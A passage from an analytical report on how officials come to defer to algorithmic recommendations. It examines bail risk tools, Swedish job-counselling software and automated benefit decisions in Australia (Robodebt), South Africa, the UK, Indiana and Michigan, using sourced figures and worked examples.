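Suppose *q* is 0.5, *D* is 2 and *M* is 10. The judge then sets money bail for anyone with more than a 10 per cent risk of misconduct. If she can point to the legislature's recommendation when something goes wrong, *M* might fall to 5, which would raise her cut-off to 20 per cent. She would then release a defendant with a 15 per cent risk without money bail, even though her estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

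Judges can start to override less often without anyone ordering them to agree. In a benefits office, a software supplier could cause the same change with an update that adds "recommended: refuse" beneath a score that officials have seen for years.

Albright measured the effect of the recommendation but inferred why it had that effect. Some judges may have followed the new default because they respected the legislature's wishes, or to avoid giving even a brief explanation. Evidence from Virginia gives the blame theory some further support. The state's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, yet average sentences fell after it was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an offender who featured in political attack advertisements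 in the 1980s. Many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended.

### When blame should matter more than habit

Fear of blame can rise or fall within weeks as public attention shifts, while a habit should outlast whatever started it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports the pattern expected from fear among bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before the vote, judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little, so the extra deference doesn't seem to have made the public much safer.

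Fear of blame should therefore influence officials more than habit does when one kind of mistake is visible and traceable to a single official, as when a released defendant commits a violent crime. For this to happen, the recommendation must also come from a source whose authority outsiders accept as an excuse. The press will rarely name an official who wrongly refuses a claim for food assistance, so she probably agrees with the software more because it is quick and routine than because she fears blame.

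A judge is safer following a recommendation to detain than one to release. Either gives her an excuse, but if she detains the defendant, nobody can show that the defendant would have behaved well. Twenty-nine US states elect their trial judges, and an opponent can still attack a judge for a release that followed the recommendation. This might be one reason why the effect in Kentucky faded. A new law is a good excuse while people are talking about it, but a few years later voters may have forgotten it, and the judge still has her old routine.

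Habit can also lead officials to override a tool. Kentucky's judges had an established way of setting bail and could return to it. Officials who start work after a tool arrives have no earlier practice to return to, so they are more likely to agree with it out of habit. Comparing override rates by when officials joined would test this. It would also show whether overrides fell because officials changed their behaviour or because some of them left.

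### Most bail judges did worse when they overrode

A decline in overrides is a loss only if the overrides were improving decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that judges have information that risk tools lack, such as signs of remorse, but also react to things that predict little or nothing, including their own fatigue. Overriding improves a prediction when the extra information helps more than these irrelevant reactions hurt. Their review of research, mostly from the United States, found that judges override often and that risk tools have had at most modest effects on their decisions. They found little evidence on when overrides help.

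The tools leave room for improvement. In one set of studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, pretrial tools had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.64 to 0.73. The AUC is the probability that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who goes on to commit misconduct than to a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing would achieve 0.5.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang tested whether bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city improved on an algorithm's recommendations by overriding them. Nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have come to court. But if judges receive similar mixes of cases, the lenient ones release some of the kinds of people that strict ones detain. Researchers can use those releases to estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved, and then compare each judge with the algorithm at the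 same release rate.

Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most did no better than if they had picked at random which recommendations to override.

Overriding at random does harm because it throws away the information in the score. Suppose a judge releases as many people as the tool recommends but swaps ten of them, detaining ten people with a 10 per cent risk of misconduct and releasing ten with a 30 per cent risk. If those estimates are right, she should expect three cases of misconduct from the ten she releases, compared with one if she had followed the tool. To do as well as the tool, she has to know enough about the individuals to avoid the two extra cases.

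If the typical judge in this city had overridden the algorithm less, fewer released defendants would have got into trouble, even with the same number of people in jail. But one judge in ten did at least as well as the algorithm, and a general fall in overrides would remove those judges' corrections along with everyone else's mistakes. The court's overall override rate can't show whether corrections or mistakes are disappearing. To tell, an agency would have to track results for each official, which takes many cases per person and is likely to make officials more cautious about overriding.

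The comparison also assumes that bail serves only to prevent misconduct. That is fairly close to the legal standard, which requires judges to set the lowest bail that will ensure court attendance and public safety. It would be a poor basis for evaluating the Virginia judges, who were also weighing culpability.

Overrides are worth more when the tool malfunctions. Screeners in Allegheny County were less likely to follow faulty scores, but judges may not be as resistant. Albright cites earlier research by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that errors in calculating recommended sentences affected the sentences judges passed. Even if judges override at random most of the year, a court might still need their scepticism when the software fails, and managers can learn little about that from average results under normal conditions.

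### Swedish job counsellors served neither of their two aims

Job counsellors elsewhere have been less willing to accept software's advice than the clerks in Polish job centres. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) describes a randomised pilot in which counsellors with a statistical tool followed so few of its recommendations that their clients' employment was no different from that of other jobseekers. Rambjer's own study concerns the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2022, where an algorithm predicted each jobseeker's chance of finding work and recommended a support programme, such as job-search coaching or training, for those with the poorest prospects. Counsellors could override the algorithm.

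The agency wanted programmes to reach the people most in need and to raise total employment, but these aims can conflict. One jobseeker might have a 20 per cent chance of finding work without a programme and 25 per cent with one, while another might have a 50 per cent chance without a programme and 65 per cent with one. The second would gain more from a programme even though the first needs help more. The algorithm predicted only the chance of finding work, so a counsellor who could tell who would benefit from a programme might improve on it.

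Jobseekers chose a time for a remote meeting without knowing which counsellor they would get, and the agency allocated counsellors to meetings more or less at random. Private contractors then provided the job-search help, and a separate unit monitored the jobseekers. A counsellor could therefore affect the outcome only by deciding the jobseeker's assignment, which makes comparisons between counsellors unusually reliable.

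Rambjer measured how well programmes reached those in need by looking at the people whom counsellors left to search for work alone. If many of them find work, the counsellor has mostly kept the programme places for people who needed them. The share who found work was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been had counsellors followed the algorithm while assigning the same share of people to programmes. Only 20 per cent of counsellors beat the algorithm. Counsellors who departed from its recommendations more often also had lower employment among their clients overall, so on average the departures improved neither targeting nor employment.

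Bad predictions don't fully explain this. Counsellors had to record a reason for departing from a recommendation to use a programme. Rambjer found that the people they had described as likely to find work in these cases did so more often than a random selection would have. The counsellors evidently knew something about their clients' prospects, though this doesn't show that they predicted better than the algorithm. Rambjer concludes that many departures reflected other aims.

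Fairness between immigrants and people born in Sweden may have been one of the counsellors' aims. The algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their prospects as a group justified. Counsellors partly offset this by giving more places to natives, but natives' employment then fell and immigrants' employment didn't change. The counsellors corrected a bias if a programme place is a benefit that the state should share out fairly, but if the aim is to get people into work, they left natives worse off without helping immigrants.

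People on a programme can take longer to find a job because they have less time to search, but this is unlikely to fully explain the lower employment. The overall result holds when Rambjer leaves out people who were still on a programme at follow-up.

The Swedish counsellors probably had less to add than many other officials would, because they met each jobseeker remotely and had no clients of their own to follow over time. People who needed a translator or couldn't register online went to local offices, which the study doesn't cover, and a conversation might have revealed more about them than the database held. If an office stops visiting families and phoning employers, its officials' overrides may become less accurate as well as less frequent, and a later study could find those overrides worth very little.

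## Benefit decisions that rest on one data source: Australia, South Africa and the United Kingdom

Agencies in Australia, South Africa and the United Kingdom have run schemes in which one kind of data (tax records, bank deposits or flight records) largely determined who lost or was denied a benefit. Evidence that could have contradicted the data arrived too late or not at all, so even sceptical officials had little basis for an override.

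Investigators of these schemes have mostly counted wrong debts, refusals and suspensions rather than overrides. The British case comes closest to a measurement of overrides, because the tax authority ran its scheme first with a check by experienced staff and then without it.

### How averaging creates a false debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services began in 2015 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by the country's financial regulator, the scheme covered payments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department compared what recipients had reported earning with the tax office's figures. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but a tax figure could cover a whole year, so the department spread it evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging.

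An invented and simplified benefit shows how this goes wrong. It pays $500 a fortnight. Recipients can earn $150 a fortnight without losing any of it, and lose 50 cents for every dollar above that. For earnings over $150,

benefit = 500 − 0.5 × (earnings − 150),

with a minimum of zero.

A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims no benefits. She then loses her job, earns nothing from January to June, and correctly receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. Her employer reports $26,000 for the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is $1,000 a fortnight.

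| | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | $500 | $75 |
| Benefit due in total | $6,500 | $975 |
| Benefit paid | $6,500 | $6,500 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $5,525. The real scheme could automatically add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the debt to $6,077.50.

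Averaging is reliable only when earnings are steady, so it can also miss a real overpayment. Suppose another recipient earns nothing in one fortnight and $300 in the next, all year, and reports none of it. She is due only $425 in each of the 13 fortnights she works, so she is overpaid $975 over the year. Her average is $150 a fortnight, which is the most a recipient can earn before the payment is reduced, so the calculation shows no debt.

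Casual workers' earnings are often uneven, which makes income averaging unreliable for them. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an academic who also prepared an expert report on the scheme, notes that Australia has amended its social security law more than 20 times since 1980 to encourage part-time and casual work. People who had done what the law encouraged were therefore among the most likely to get a false debt.

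### The department stops asking employers

The department had used averaging before Robodebt. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, the main change was that the department could now raise a debt from the tax figure even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Self-Employed Australia reproduces this passage of the commission's report. Previously, compliance officers contacted the recipient, examined the file and used legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. In the example, one call to the woman's old employer would have established that she stopped work in December.

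Recipients now had to disprove the figure. The department gave them a gross amount and a period of employment, which might not match the time they had worked. Anyone who didn't supply details to contradict the figure got a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that people often needed payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself. Someone who had thrown her payslips away could get a debt even if she was right about her earnings. The law also required the department to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight.

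Some frontline staff probably had doubts. The Royal Commission recommended better ways for them to give feedback, and processes for managers to review and respond to it, which suggests that concerns had not been getting through. But an official who doubted the method still wouldn't have known which debts were false. If the file held only a tax figure and no reply from the recipient, she had no factual reason to cancel that debt.

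The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, or about $2,000 each on average.

### Tribunal rulings that stayed private

Recipients could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled against the department in cases about averaging, and similar decisions followed. According to the Royal Commission, as quoted in the Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department didn't appeal but "felt free to reject the reasoning" and carried on averaging. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public.

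A successful appeal therefore helped only the person who brought it. Other recipients and their advisers couldn't read the first-tier rulings to learn that the same argument might work for them, which probably also reduced the number of appeals.

The rulings didn't always reach the people inside the department who needed them either. *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (The New Daily, 2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the Royal Commission she hadn't read a key decision. She also hadn't read legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. She said that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, so the bigger problem may have been that nobody had the job of noticing rulings that undermined the whole method. The Royal Commission recommended setting up a system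 to bring such rulings to senior officials' attention and publishing important first-tier decisions.

The figure of 13,000 also gives a rough upper limit on how often people took Robodebt to the tribunal. If every decision had concerned the scheme, the tribunal would have made about 57,000 Robodebt decisions between mid-2015 and November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone. That is one decision for every seven people from whom the department wrongly recovered money. The true number must have been much lower, because the tribunal also decided other disputes.

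### Counting deposits as income in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to adults who can't support themselves. The government introduced it in May 2020 for people without work during the pandemic and later extended it to others with little or no income. The High Court judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025) describes the application process and rules on whether it was lawful.

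Applicants fill in an online form. The South African Social Security Agency (Sassa) then checks their details against government databases and asks their bank how much money they received that month. Anyone who received more than R624 doesn't qualify. If the database and bank results differ, the bank's result takes precedence. The bank check is fully automated and doesn't factor in why the applicant received the money.

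In Daily Maverick, two lawyers whose centre took part in the case give the example of an unemployed person who collects money from relatives for her aunt's funeral. The family spends it on the burial, and Sassa then refuses her the grant because of the deposits. A deposit can also be a loan, a payment from a savings club, or money for a relative who has no account. Someone who earns R200 from odd jobs and borrows R500 from a neighbour fails the test because her deposits total R700.

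The databases were also unreliable, as both sides in the case accepted. For instance, they listed people as receiving unemployment insurance or student aid when they no longer did. The claimants cited a 2021 estimate by the Southern African Labour and Development Research Unit that 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people were wrongly refused because of outdated employment data. This estimate predates the regulations that the court examined, so it is better evidence of the errors outdated data can cause than of how many people the later system wrongly refused.

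New regulations in April 2022 made the bank check decisive, and approvals fell from 10.9 million in March to 5.6 million in April. Most of the drop came from people who didn't apply under the new rules. Applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million, while Sassa approved 69 per cent of them in both months. The same regulations made applications online-only and lowered the income threshold from R595 to R350, which may have put many people off. The threshold later rose to R624 after a legal challenge. People without a phone or data who never apply get no refusal that they could appeal or anyone could override.

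### An appeal without new evidence

Applicants had 90 days to appeal online to an independent tribunal. On appeal, regulation 6(c) barred them from submitting any evidence or information they hadn't given Sassa when they applied. The application form accepted only answers to its questions and had no way to upload anything else. An applicant therefore couldn't submit proof that a deposit was funeral money, either when she applied or on appeal.

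Under these rules, a tribunal member may suspect that a deposit wasn't income but have nothing to support a different decision. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 500 of them qualify, but only 10 of those happened to put the decisive fact on their form. A careful tribunal that follows the regulation will allow 10 appeals and leave 490 wrong refusals in place. Its overturn rate will be 1 per cent, which Sassa could cite as evidence that its decisions are accurate.

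The real rate may be about that low. Opponents of the system told the Supreme Court of Appeal in August 2026 that 99 per cent of appeals failed, and called such figures a "massive red flag", according to allAfrica (2026). Some people who lost may have been ineligible, but an agency that refuses people without asking for an explanation would normally lose far more appeals if appellants could bring new evidence.

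The state conceded in the High Court that the appeal was too narrow and should allow new evidence and a full rehearing. This concession affected the rest of its case, because the National Treasury had defended the bank check partly by arguing that appeals would correct wrongful exclusions. Twala doubted that a wider appeal would be enough, since people would still wait too long for money they needed for food.

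### What the regulations did, and what Sassa chose

Regulations caused much of this restriction, and that part isn't erosion. The regulations required people to apply and appeal online, authorised the bank check and excluded new evidence. Officials and tribunal members could not have removed these barriers by being more vigilant.

The regulations didn't define "income", so Sassa chose to count all money that an applicant received. Twala held that income means regular money from work or investments, and that "financial support", which also counts, means money the person has a right to receive. Sassa could have adopted this reading earlier, but it would then have needed a way to ask applicants about their deposits, because wages and loans look the same in a monthly total.

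The Treasury defended the rules, arguing that a grant on this scale needs strong protection against fraud and that no other method could prove people's means as reliably. Twala agreed that safeguards were necessary but concluded that the government meant the rules to cut the number of recipients and save money. He noted that the government had budgeted for 10.5 million recipients, although it estimated that more than 18.3 million people had insufficient means.

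In January 2025 he found several of the regulations unconstitutional. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), these included the regulations that authorised the bank and database checks. The Institute for Economic Justice, one of the two organisations that brought the case, had supported it with affidavits from 79 grant applicants. The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the government warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year. The judges asked whether public kiosks and other help were enough for people without phones or digital skills. They reserved judgment and appear not to have ruled by early October 2026.

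### The payroll check that HMRC dropped

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents usually lose it if they leave the country for more than eight weeks, but some move abroad without telling HMRC. In 2024 HMRC tried to find them by using travel records held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what happened.

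In the pilot, the Home Office compared 200,000 claimants with airline data and flagged those who seemed to have been away for at least 12 weeks. HMRC knew that the airline data included passengers who had cancelled at the last minute and missed the return of people who flew out but came home by ferry or train. Experienced staff therefore checked HMRC's payroll system, Pay As You Earn (PAYE), for signs that flagged parents were still working in the UK. Of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated, staff dropped 527 (12.6 per cent) on this evidence before contacting the family, in effect overriding the match.

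When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it moved the payroll check to the end of the process. Staff now suspended payments before asking parents for proof. The share of matches that staff dropped before suspension because of payroll evidence fell from 12.6 per cent to zero. HMRC told the auditors that staff made each suspension decision manually. Staff still had authority to leave a payment alone, but the check that had given their colleagues a reason to do so now came after the suspension.

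The government told Parliament that HMRC left out the check "in order to streamline the process" (UK Parliament, 2025). According to the National Audit Office, HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary workers it had hired when the staff it had planned to use, who had experience of tax credits, weren't available in time. The check takes some judgment because a payroll record may show a pension or a foreign employer rather than a current UK job. Operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed to drop the check at a workshop in May 2025. No senior official was responsible for the whole scheme, and HMRC made no formal assessment of the risk.

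Another change was accidental. The pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the rollout covered five years, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had started. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* describes Simon Pilbrow, who took his family to Vienna for five days in 2023 and flew both ways through Heathrow. Two years later, HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return and had stopped his child benefit. A search limited to the previous 12 months would not have picked up that trip. In Northern Ireland, parents who had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin could appear in the data to have emigrated.

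### How many suspensions were wrong

By October 2025 HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The table shows the National Audit Office's figures for what HMRC had decided about them by April 2026. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check before suspension | 527 | 0 |
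| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by payroll check after suspension | 0 | 5,327 |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |
| Eligible or cleared, as a share of suspensions | 39% | 59% |

In the rollout, HMRC suspended payments to 14,156 people whom it later cleared or found eligible. The missing payroll check explains only some of these suspensions. Staff would have prevented about 3,000 suspensions if they had dropped matches at the same rate as in the pilot, and 5,327 if they had dropped everyone whom the later check cleared. The other 8,829 people would still have lost their payments, at least for a time, because HMRC suspended payments before making enquiries. Even in the pilot, which HMRC counted as a success, it stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families.

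Neither total is exact. HMRC thinks more people passed in the rollout because it eventually let them confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some it cleared may not have qualified. The later payroll check was also more lenient than the original. HMRC's process was to end the benefit of anyone who didn't reply, so the 9,010 claimants counted as ineligible may include eligible parents who never managed to answer the letter.

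PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports a higher, earlier count of 17,048 payments resumed by the end of December 2025. By then, HMRC had finished only a tenth of the enquiries in which it would find the claimant ineligible, so it may have resumed some payments and later stopped them.

The scheme found many wrong payments. HMRC estimates gross savings of £60 million from the rollout, and its other child benefit checks find fraud or error in about half of the cases they examine. But parents who had never moved abroad had to prove it. HMRC asked them for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, three months of bank statements and a summary from a doctor. For trips to most European countries, it sent parents a 14-page form with 73 questions, 27 of them about their partner. Many of these parents had employers who were sending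 HMRC payroll data the whole time.

### Phone calls corrected more than appeals did

Parents could ask HMRC for formal reconsideration only after it had decided to end their benefit, and could then appeal. Most corrections came informally, before that decision. HMRC handled 403 calls about the scheme in the week of 22 September and 3,205 in the week five weeks later. Calls also rose from 4 per cent of open enquiries in mid-September to 16 per cent in late October, so the increase wasn't just due to more people being in the scheme.

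HMRC reacted within weeks. It stopped opening new enquiries, apologised, set up a dedicated phone team and brought back a simplified payroll check. It trained its new staff to run the check, although in May it had considered the original version too hard for them. By mid-November HMRC had used the check to restore 5,327 payments without needing documents from those parents.

Formal challenges were much rarer. As of April 2026, HMRC had reopened 507 cases after claimants it had initially judged ineligible asked for reconsideration. That is about 5 per cent of roughly 9,500 judgments of ineligibility. The true rate of challenge is higher, because the 507 exclude challenges that HMRC had already settled. Complaints about child benefit didn't rise, and HMRC had paid compensation to only 51 people, £3,200 in total. A manager who watched only appeals, complaints and compensation would have seen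 little sign that thousands of eligible families were without their money. The calls, MPs and the press gave an earlier warning.

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with about 50 new cases a week. It now checks payroll records before writing to anyone, includes ferry and rail journeys, and gives parents a month to reply before it suspends a payment. The audit doesn't yet include the number of matches staff dropped under the new process, which would show whether overrides have returned to the level of the pilot.

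### Who held the missing fact

| | Australia | South Africa | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data behind the decision | Tax records | Bank deposits | Flight records |
| Missing evidence | Earnings in each fortnight | The reason for a deposit | Signs of current UK work |
| Who had it | The employer and sometimes the recipient | The applicant | HMRC, for parents on a payroll |
| What kept it out | A budget measure and the department's practice | Regulations and Sassa's reading of "income" | A decision at a staff workshop |
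| Could a challenge bring it in? | Yes, but the department didn't change its method | Only if it was on the original form | Yes, with documents and later by phone |

The British case is the closest of the three to erosion. Parliament didn't change the eligibility rules, and nobody told staff to agree with the travel data. But the people at the workshop decided to remove a step, and an auditor could later identify the meeting. The Australian change was a government budget measure. These cases are therefore good evidence that errors go uncorrected when contrary facts don't reach officials, but weaker evidence that officials gradually stop collecting such facts of their own accord. An inquiry would have more trouble finding a gradual change like that, because there would be no budget paper or workshop to trace it to.

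How hard it is to restore a pathway depends on who has the evidence. HMRC could do it within weeks because it already held the payroll records. Australia's department would have had to write to employers again, which takes longer but had been normal practice. In South Africa, Sassa would have to ask the applicant why a cousin sent her R500, because even a better database wouldn't record the reason. An official or a tribunal would then have to decide whether to believe her.

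HMRC's fix has a similar limit. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* notes that payroll checks don't cover parents who are self-employed or living on benefits. If the travel data are wrong about these parents, they still have to prove that they came home.

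## Offices that move staff from deciding cases to processing them

Even when the decisive fact is in the file, an official needs time to find it. She may lose that time if managers expect software to assess the cases and so cut staff or increase caseloads.

### Minutes per case

Suppose a benefits office has ten officials who each spend six hours a day on cases, or 3,600 minutes in all. With 120 cases a day, they have 30 minutes for each, just enough to read the file and check the software's recommendation against it. If the office gets busier or loses staff, they have to accept some recommendations without reading the file, which takes two minutes per case.

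Let *m* be the minutes available per case, *r* the minutes a full review takes and *q* the minutes it takes to accept a recommendation unread. When *m* is between *q* and *r*, the share of cases that officials can review is

(*m* − *q*) / (*r* − *q*).

| | Minutes per case | Share reviewed | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 officials, 120 cases | 30 | 100% | 12% |
| 10 officials, 180 cases | 20 | 64% | 7.7% |
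| 6 officials, 120 cases | 18 | 57% | 6.9% |
| 6 officials, 180 cases | 12 | 36% | 4.3% |

The last column assumes that officials override 12 per cent of the recommendations they review and none of the others. The override rate falls by almost two thirds between the first row and the last, even though officials trust the software no more than before.

The table also assumes that officials pick files at random, but they would probably read the suspicious ones first. If the 36 per cent of files they read in the last row included three quarters of the cases worth overriding, the override rate would be 9 per cent.

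Software can also make reviews quicker. If it gathers and organizes the documents so well that a review takes 12 minutes, six officials can review all 180 cases. Cutting staff therefore reduces review only if it removes more staff time than the software saves. Software doesn't always save time, and child-protection investigations became longer in US counties that adopted a screening tool. Software can also make cases so easy to open that their number rises, as happened with Robodebt.

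### Indiana replaces caseworkers with a queue

In 2006 Indiana decided to let people apply for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid online or by phone instead of through a local caseworker. Governor Mitch Daniels had called the existing system the worst in America. Saving money was an explicit aim, and *Governor accepts recommendation to modernize FSSA eligibility processes* (Office of Gov. Mitch Daniels, 2006) put the expected administrative savings at nearly $500 million. In December the state signed a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract with IBM and its partners. According to the Office of Gov. Mitch Daniels (2006), the contractors would receive and process the information, while state employees would still make every final decision on eligibility.

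*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023) reports that about 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees then moved from the state's payroll to the contractors. Under federal law, only state staff hired through the merit system could authorise food stamps. The federal regulator wanted a contingency plan in case too few of these staff remained, according to the Indiana Daily Student's *Outsourcing plan for Indiana's welfare system begins with state workers switch* (2007).

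The staffing figures support the worry. If the remaining 700 employees had taken over all the work of 2,200, a case that used to get 30 minutes would have got less than ten. The real drop must have been smaller, because the contractors' staff prepared the cases. But the official who approved or refused a claim now depended on a file that others had put together.

*Perdue v. Murphy*, a 2010 decision of the Court of Appeals of Indiana, says that each client previously had a caseworker who conducted the interview, processed changes, answered questions and usually had the paper file to hand. In the new system, computers scheduled the interviews, which were often held by phone, and staff at regional centres scanned documents into electronic files. Wu and Meyer add that workers picked up individual tasks from a computerised queue, and that callers reached a different person each time. If a client's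 payslip went missing, a caseworker who remembered seeing it could have corrected the record, but a worker who had only one task from that case usually couldn't.

The court cites an estimate that 1.2 per cent of documents remained "un-indexed", meaning that nobody had matched them to a case. If a client has to send ten documents, and each independently has a 1.2 per cent chance of going missing, the chance of losing at least one is about 11 per cent. A single missing document could be enough for a refusal. Wu and Meyer, citing Virginia Eubanks's book on automated welfare systems, put the backlog at about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 by early 2009.

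### Refusals for "failure to cooperate"

When a document was missing, the agency could refuse or end benefits for "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility". The notice might contain only that phrase, without identifying the document. Lawyers for the claimants said this could happen to someone who had cooperated fully if the agency had lost the document, never properly asked for it, asked for something it had no right to demand, or rejected another document that proved the same fact.

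The trial court accepted the agency's notices because clients had earlier received a list of what to send. The Court of Appeals disagreed because clients still had to guess which item the agency thought was missing. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court also held that the notices explained too little, but it allowed the agency to refuse food stamps for failure to cooperate. By then, the agency had stopped using that general reason code.

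According to Wu and Meyer, citing Eubanks, call-centre workers who had fallen behind sometimes recommended refusing applications early to make their processing times look better, then advised the applicants to reapply or appeal. A state employee could have rejected such a recommendation, but the file might not have shown that the missing document was waiting in a backlog. If the applicant reapplied instead of appealing, the wrong refusal wouldn't be counted in appeal uptake either.

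Eubanks told NPR that the state issued a million refusals in the first three years of the experiment, 54 per cent more than in the previous three. The refusal rate may not have risen, because applications also rose sharply during the recession, when unemployment more than doubled. If applications also rose by 54 per cent, the agency refused the same share as before.

The effect on appeals is harder to establish. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid complained in 2009 that Indiana was refusing benefits without properly telling people about their right to appeal, which would tend to reduce the number of appeals. Appeals could also succeed too late to help. Indiana cut off Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed a renewal appointment while in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died, according to The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*.

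The enrolment figures are better evidence of harm than the count of refusals. Wu and Meyer compared 59 counties that got the new system with counties that didn't, before and after the change. A year after the system was introduced, enrolment was 15 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been for food stamps, 24 per cent lower for cash assistance and 4 per cent lower for Medicaid.

Much of the gap between the programmes arose because families on cash assistance had to renew their eligibility every six months, while people on Medicaid usually renewed once a year. Each renewal sent a case back through the queue, where another document could go missing.

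A fall in the number of people on benefits doesn't always mean more mistakes, because a stricter system could also have removed people who weren't eligible. But those who dropped out at renewal tended to have lower incomes, less education and more disabilities than those who stayed on, so it is unlikely that most of them had become ineligible. Among new applicants, by contrast, the system mainly deterred people in less need. Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 per cent lower four years after the state abandoned the system.

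### How the contract ended

State officials praised the project long after federal regulators had begun to complain. The Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) recounts that problems appeared as soon as the first twelve counties switched in October 2007. A federal regulator later wrote that applications there were taking longer than before, Government Technology reported. Yet in May 2008 the head of the state agency told legislators that it was serving more people, and faster, than ever. That December, the governor called the new system "far better than what preceded it".

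Both could point to real achievements, since an office can serve more people in total during a recession even while turning away many who qualify. Indiana stopped extending the system in January 2009 and demanded a formal improvement plan in March. In October it gave notice that it was ending the contract. Around the same time, a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction over late food stamp decisions, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal. The state moved eligibility decisions back to local offices and gave clients more chances to meet staff in person. The Indianapolis Business Journal's *Feds assess $1.2M fine for food-stamp errors* reports that federal officials also fined the state $1.2 million for paying the wrong amount of food stamps in 7.1 per cent of cases, compared with 4.4 per cent nationally.

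IBM and the state sued each other. IBM blamed the recession and the 2008 floods, and the state had also added work, including a new health plan that attracted far more applications than the state had forecast. The trial court found no material breach, but the state supreme court ruled in 2016 that IBM's failures together amounted to one. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Int'l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State* (2019) records damages of $128 million, less about $49.5 million that the state owed IBM.

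Indiana is only partly a case of erosion, because the state deliberately abolished the assigned caseworker. State employees kept the final say over cases but lost most of what had made it useful, such as colleagues who knew the family. Nobody published how often they departed from a contractor's recommendation, so the decline in their review is inferred from how the work changed.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

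From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), decide some fraud cases without an official. When the system found a conflict between what a claimant and an employer had reported, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. If the claimant didn't reply, the system could treat the claim as fraudulent.

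In Indiana, an overworked employee could at least have stopped a bad refusal. When MiDAS decided a case alone, no investigator took part in the decision, so none could override it. The first person to examine the evidence might be the one who heard the appeal. A claimant who had never seen the questionnaire might not know they had a decision to appeal until the agency tried to collect the money.

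In a state review of 22,427 fraud findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement, the agency concluded that 20,965, or 93 per cent, weren't fraud. People often misquote this figure. The Contrarian applies it to all of the system's "flags", but the review didn't cover findings in which staff took part or discrepancies that never led to a finding. The figure also doesn't mean that 93 per cent of these people had received the right amount, because someone can be overpaid through an honest mistake.

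The agency re-examined cases whether or not anyone had challenged them, so the figure, unlike an overturn rate, doesn't depend on who chose to appeal.

### A trial in which automation slowed the office down

*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which automating workflow slowed work at Peru's national environmental enforcement agency. Legal analysts there decide whether companies broke the rules and propose fines. Their cases expire after nine months, or twelve with an extension, so slow work can let a company escape punishment.

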